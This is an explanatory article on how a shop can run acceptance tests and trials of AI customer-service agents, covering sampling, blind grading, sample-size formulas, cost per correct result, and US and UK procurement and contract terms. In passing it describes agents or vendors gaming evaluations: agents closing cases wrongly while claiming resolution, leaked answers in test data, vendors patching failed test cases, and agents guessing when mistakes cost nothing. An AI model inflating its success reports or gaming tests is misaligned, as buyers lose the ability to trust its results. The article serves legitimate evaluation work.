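In an acceptance test, buyers run the product on their own cases and apply their own success rule to decide whether to buy or pay for it. For example, a shop could draw 200 conversations at random from the past three months, without excluding the ones that took staff an hour. Managers who pick "typical" cases instead tend to leave out the hard ones.

A random sample contains few cases of any rare type. If 5% of conversations are disputed charges, the shop can expect only about ten in its sample of 200, so it may want to test 40 more disputes. It should report the results for those 40 separately. If an agent solves 70% of the random sample but only 20% of the extra disputes, combining all 240 gives 62%, which is too low for the shop's normal mix of work.

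The vendor needs some past conversations to set up its agent, but the shop should keep the 200 test cases out of that material. Otherwise the agent may find the staff's original answers in its files.

The shop also has to restore each case to how it stood when the customer wrote. Otherwise the agent may see information the staff didn't have, such as an order record that now shows the courier lost the parcel. *Open Security Benchmark* (Engelberg, Arenzon and Goldberg, 2026) solved a similar problem for security agents by freezing a copy of a company's records and letting only the grader see the answers. It also reports each measure of quality separately, because a single total hides the reason for a failure.

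Past customers can't reply to a new agent, so an employee has to play each one, using only the facts the real customer had. This makes the test less realistic, because an employee is likely to be more patient and write more clearly than a real customer with a missing parcel.

The shop writes down its success rule before anyone sees a result. For example, a result is correct if the agent solved the customer's problem within shop policy, took the right action in the order system and promised nothing false. It is a handover if the agent passed the case to staff, and wrong if the agent closed the case in any other way. The shop should also decide in advance what result would justify buying, because people who have spent a month on a project find it easy to count a result that falls just short as a success.

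Two people then grade every conversation without knowing which system produced it. The staff's original replies are mixed in, so the present process is graded by the same standard. Before grading starts, someone removes names and sign-offs and shuffles the order. Graders may still recognise an agent by its style.

Unintentional grading errors also make two systems look more alike. If graders pass 10% of failures and fail 5% of successes, a true gap of 10 percentage points in success rate will look like 8.5 points on average.

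### How many cases to test

If an agent succeeds on a share p of n randomly chosen cases, the 95% confidence interval is approximately

$$p \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

If an agent succeeds on 70% of 200 test cases, the margin of error is about 6 percentage points either way. Halving that margin takes four times as many cases.

| Cases | Margin at a 70% success rate |
|---|---|
| 50 | ±13 points |
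| 100 | ±9 points |
| 200 | ±6 points |
| 400 | ±4.5 points |
| 800 | ±3 points |

Comparing two agents takes more cases if each gets its own separate sample, because both results are uncertain. For an 80% chance of detecting a real difference at the usual 5% significance level (80% power), each agent needs

$$n = \frac{\left[1.96\sqrt{2\bar p(1-\bar p)} + 0.84\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)}\right]^2}{(p_1-p_2)^2}$$

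cases, where $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the true success rates and $\bar p$ is their average. For 70% and 60%, this gives about 356 cases each, or 712 in total. With only 200 each, the shop would have about a 55% chance of detecting the difference.

Running both agents on the same cases usually needs far fewer. A forgotten password is easy for both and a three-way billing dispute is hard for both, so such cases say nothing about which agent is better. With separate samples, one agent may get more of the easy cases by luck. With shared cases that can't happen, and only the cases on which the agents' results differ affect the comparison. If ψ is the share of cases that exactly one agent solves and δ is the gap between their success rates, the number of cases needed is

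$$n = \frac{\left[1.96\sqrt{\psi} + 0.84\sqrt{\psi-\delta^2}\right]^2}{\delta^2}$$

Suppose 15% of the cases are solved only by Agent A and 5% only by Agent B. Then ψ is 0.20, δ is 0.10, and 155 shared cases are enough. The saving depends on how much the agents' successes overlap. If their successes were independent, ψ would be 0.46 and the shop would need about 359 shared cases. That is as many runs per agent as separate samples would require, but half as many cases to collect.

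### Cost per correct result

Suppose the 200 cases give these results:

| | Correct | Handed to staff | Wrong but closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 140 | 40 | 20 |
| Agent B | 120 | 76 | 4 |
| Present staff | 194 | – | 6 |

Agent A closed 160 of the 200 conversations, matching the advertised 80%. The vendor's number is reproducible, but it isn't valid as a claim about solved problems, because only 70% of the results were correct, with an interval of about 64% to 76%.

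Agent A still solved more cases than Agent B. If Agent A solved 30 cases that Agent B failed, and Agent B solved 10 that Agent A failed, two equally good agents would produce a split that uneven in only about 2 of 1,000 tests. But Agent A also made five times as many mistakes that nobody would notice at the time, and the shop has to pay for those.

The shop can compare the options by their cost per correct result:

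$$\text{cost per correct result} = \frac{\text{fees} + \text{checking} + \text{staff work and repair} + \text{undetected errors}}{\text{number of correct results}}$$

Assume that staff time costs $6 per conversation and that an undetected error costs $40 on average, through mistaken refunds, repeat calls and lost customers. Staff check one in ten of the conversations the agent closes, at $2 each, and repair any errors they find. For simplicity, they get every handed-over case right. The costs per 1,000 conversations are then:

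| | Agent A | Agent B | Staff only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vendor's fees | $500 | $1,000 | – |
| Checking | $160 | $124 | – |
| Staff handling conversations | $1,200 | $2,280 | $6,000 |
| Repairing errors found | $60 | $12 | – |
| Undetected errors | $3,600 | $720 | $1,200 |
| Total | $5,520 | $4,136 | $7,200 |
| Correct results in the end | 910 | 982 | 970 |
| Cost per correct result | $6.07 | $4.21 | $7.42 |

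Agent B is the better choice because it hands over many cases that Agent A gets wrong. This is true even though Agent B charges twice as much, advertises a lower success rate and does solve fewer cases on its own.

The $40 cost of an undetected error is the least reliable number in the table, so the shop should check how far off it could be before the decision changes. Agent A becomes the better choice if the cost is below about $17, and it is worse than having no agent at all if the cost is above about $60. The error rate is also uncertain, since 20 errors in 200 is compatible with a true rate of anywhere from about 7% to 15%.

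More checking could also reverse the result. If staff checked every conversation that Agent A closed and caught every error, Agent A's cost per correct result would fall to $3.90, below Agent B's. But for Agent A to cost less, staff would have to catch about 92% of its errors before any damage was done, and a mistaken refund may be paid out before anyone reads the conversation.

The test would take about 130 hours if each conversation takes five minutes to act out and each grader spends five minutes on it. At $30 an hour, that is about $4,000, while the difference in total cost between the two agents is about $13,800 a month.

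### The live trial

A test on past cases can't show how real customers will react, so the shop brings in Agent B in stages. For two weeks the agent only drafts replies, and staff decide whether to send them. Then a random 5% of conversations, about 500 a month, go to the agent while the rest go to staff as before. The selection is random because if the agent got only the night-time chats, the comparison would also reflect differences between customers who write at night and those who write during the day.

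At this stage staff check every conversation the agent closes. In the acceptance test, 2% of Agent B's results were wrong, so the shop should expect about ten errors in 500 conversations. It could agree to pause the trial after 20 errors, which would be very unlikely if the true rate were still 2%. Even if there were no serious failures in the month's 500 conversations, the shop could conclude only that the rate of such failures is probably below about 0.6% (the rule of three).

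The shop also counts how many customers in each group come back about the same problem within seven days, by any channel. It needs about 640 conversations in each group to tell a repeat rate of 14% from one of 9%, which takes five to six weeks at this volume. The shop should set the end date in advance and stop early only to prevent harm. If it checks the figures every week and stops at the first good week, it will sometimes approve a bad agent by luck.

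If the results hold, the buyer can raise the agent's share to 25% and then further. Staff should keep serving a small group of customers so that the comparison continues through the busy season.

### What government purchasing rules require

The US government has written many of these precautions into its purchasing rules. In memorandum M-25-22, *Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government*, the White House budget office tells federal agencies to test proposed AI systems before choosing one, as far as practicable (Vought, 2025). Contracts must let agencies keep evaluating the system afterwards, for example every quarter. Agencies must run their independent tests on data they have defined themselves. This data should be as similar as possible to what the system will handle in use, and the vendor shouldn't have access to it.

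Vendors must give agencies the access and time they need for these tests. An agency may let the vendor do the testing instead, but must then monitor it closely and require results detailed enough for others to verify or reproduce, if practicable. The memo also encourages agencies to tie payment to performance and to require vendors to return to the previous version if a new one doesn't perform well enough. It doesn't cover national security systems, or common commercial products such as word processors that happen to include AI.

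A second memorandum, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (Vought, 2025), supplemented M-25-22 in December 2025. It requires agencies buying a language model to request its acceptable use policy, a model, system or data card, user guides and a way to send feedback. Agencies may also ask for test results, including accuracy scores, but should avoid demanding sensitive technical data such as model weights. The memo is mainly about whether models are truthful and politically neutral, so a vendor could supply every required document without showing that its agent can do the agency's work. The memo expires after two years unless the budget office extends it.

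The most specific rules come from the General Services Administration (GSA), which buys goods and services for other agencies. Its contract clause on language models took effect on 19 October 2026, and formal rulemaking has yet to follow. The clause covers chatbots and agentic systems and overrides the vendor's conflicting terms of service, according to the law firm Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* (2026). Will (2026) reports in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* that the government can run its own automated assessments and suspend use of a model at any time. The vendor has seven days to report a material change that makes the system perform worse.

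UK guidance gives buyers more freedom. Crown Commercial Service's *Buyer's Guidance* advises them to start from a problem statement, find out how the supplier's AI works and provide dummy data where possible. Dummy data protects privacy and shows suppliers the format, but an agent that handles tidy invented cases may still fail on real ones. The guidance refers buyers to the Office for AI's *Guidelines for AI procurement* and to the *DDaT Playbook*, which has a chapter on testing and piloting. Central departments must follow the playbook or explain why they didn't. The standard questions about a supplier's use of AI are optional.

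UK public bodies can also have shortlisted suppliers build prototypes over two to six weeks, at the suppliers' expense, and choose a winner after seeing the prototypes work. In March 2026 the trade association techUK brought vendors, buyers and lawyers together to improve the questions buyers ask and to separate useful evidence about AI systems from marketing language.

### Terms for a private contract

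A private company has less bargaining power than the US government but can borrow its contract terms. *AI Contracts Need a Model Evaluation Window* (Zava, 2026) recommends starting with the right to test a replacement model while the old one is still running. GSA's clause sets a minimum test period of 30 days for a major version and 15 for a minor one, though the vendor only has to make "reasonable efforts" to provide it.

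Many vendors build on another company's model and don't control when it is retired. In that case, GSA's clause requires them only to pass on the notice within five business days and do their best to provide early access to the successor. Anthropic gave developers 61 days' notice that it would retire a version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 30 November 2026. OpenAI had scheduled its Evals testing tool to shut down the same day, so a buyer that relied on both would have had to rebuild its tests while using them to judge a new model. Zava therefore suggests checking the retirement dates of testing tools as well as models.

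After each update, the shop can run the old and new versions on the same cases. Small declines take many cases to detect. If the update changes the result on 10% of cases, finding a 5-point drop with 80% power takes about 310 cases. The shop should add recent cases each quarter and keep some hidden from the vendor, because a vendor can raise the score by fixing failed cases one by one without improving the agent much.

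The contract should also give the shop logs showing the messages, the records the agent read, its actions and the product version. GSA's clause calls for a summary of an agent's intermediate actions, as far as the system records them, and notes that the summary is not a faithful account of the model's reasoning. The shop doesn't need such an account to find out who received a refund. Zava would request a sample log during the pilot to see what is missing. The contract should give the shop, or someone it hires, the right to audit the vendor's bill against these logs.

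The shop can then pay according to its own success rule. Suppose Agent A's vendor charges $1 per resolution and bills for 8,000 in a month. The shop grades a random 200 of them and finds 175 correct, so it pays 87.5% of the bill, or $7,000. Sampling error makes that amount uncertain by about $370 either way, but accepting the error probably costs less than disputing it.

Refusing to pay for wrong answers isn't enough, however. If the vendor gets $1 for a correct answer and nothing for either a handover or a mistake, its agent might as well guess. If the contract deducts $d$ dollars for each mistake, guessing pays only when the chance of being right, $q$, satisfies

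$$q > \frac{d}{1+d}$$

A handover costs the shop $6 and an undetected error costs $40, so, leaving fees aside, the shop wants the agent to answer only when it is at least 85% likely to be right. Deducting about $5.70 from the vendor's payment for each mistake would give the vendor the same cut-off. The contract would need to cap total deductions, since few vendors would accept unlimited deductions.

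### Vendors' objections

Vendors can reasonably object that testing costs them money too, and that a contract worth a few thousand dollars a year can't cover weeks of an engineer's time. PSC (2026), an association of US government contractors, asked GSA to reduce the compliance burden in its draft clause and phase in the requirements. A buyer can offer to pay for the vendor's time, perhaps with a refund if the buyer signs, or accept a smaller test.

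Confidentiality is a more serious problem, because detailed logs may reveal a vendor's instructions to its model or another customer's data. GSA's June 2026 draft exempted trade secrets from its documentation duties, according to Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026). The shop can exempt them too, since it needs to see only what the agent did with the shop's customers, not how the vendor built it. To protect its own data, the shop should remove customers' names from the test cases and forbid the vendor to train on those cases.

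Vendors may also say that a pilot is unrepresentative, and they are often right. An agent that has just started using a shop's outdated help pages will probably do worse than it would after a month of corrections. To be fair, the buyer can give the vendor time and separate practice cases before the test, then forbid further changes during it. A pilot can also make an agent look better than it will be in later use, because the vendor may assign its best engineers to the pilot and move them to the next prospect once the customer signs. The buyer should therefore ask who will maintain the agent afterwards and repeat the test a few months later.

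A vendor may also object to a secret test because it can't check whether the test is fair. GSA's June draft let the government run unannounced tests without disclosing its benchmarks in advance, according to Jenner & Block's *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data Safeguarding Requirements*. A private buyer could share the success rule and a few sample cases before the test, and the failed conversations afterwards. The buyer should then replace the cases the vendor has seen.

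### Testing with little money

A shop with 300 conversations a month can't justify 130 hours of testing. It can instead take 50 cases, every sixth conversation from last month, and run them through a free trial in a day or so. The margin of error on the result is about 13 points either way. That is too wide to choose between two good agents, but the test can still expose a large exaggeration. For example, an agent that solves 25 of the 50 almost certainly doesn't solve 80% of that shop's cases.

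The shop can limit its losses through the contract instead of running a longer test. The contract can set monthly payments, cap spending and allow only staff to issue refunds. The shop can also ask to speak to the vendor's three most recent customers of similar size, so that the vendor will find it harder to pick only happy ones.

The easiest check is to read the conversations. A Fin customer, bosbeest, did this for 40 tickets and found that the agent had solved 7 (17.5%), while Fin had counted 16 (40%) as resolved. Both counts covered the same tickets, so the gap comes from the success rule and from bosbeest's judgement, which was not blind, rather than from an unlucky sample. The 17.5% is an imprecise forecast of the agent's future success rate, with an interval of about 9% to 32%, but even the top of that range is below Fin's 40%.
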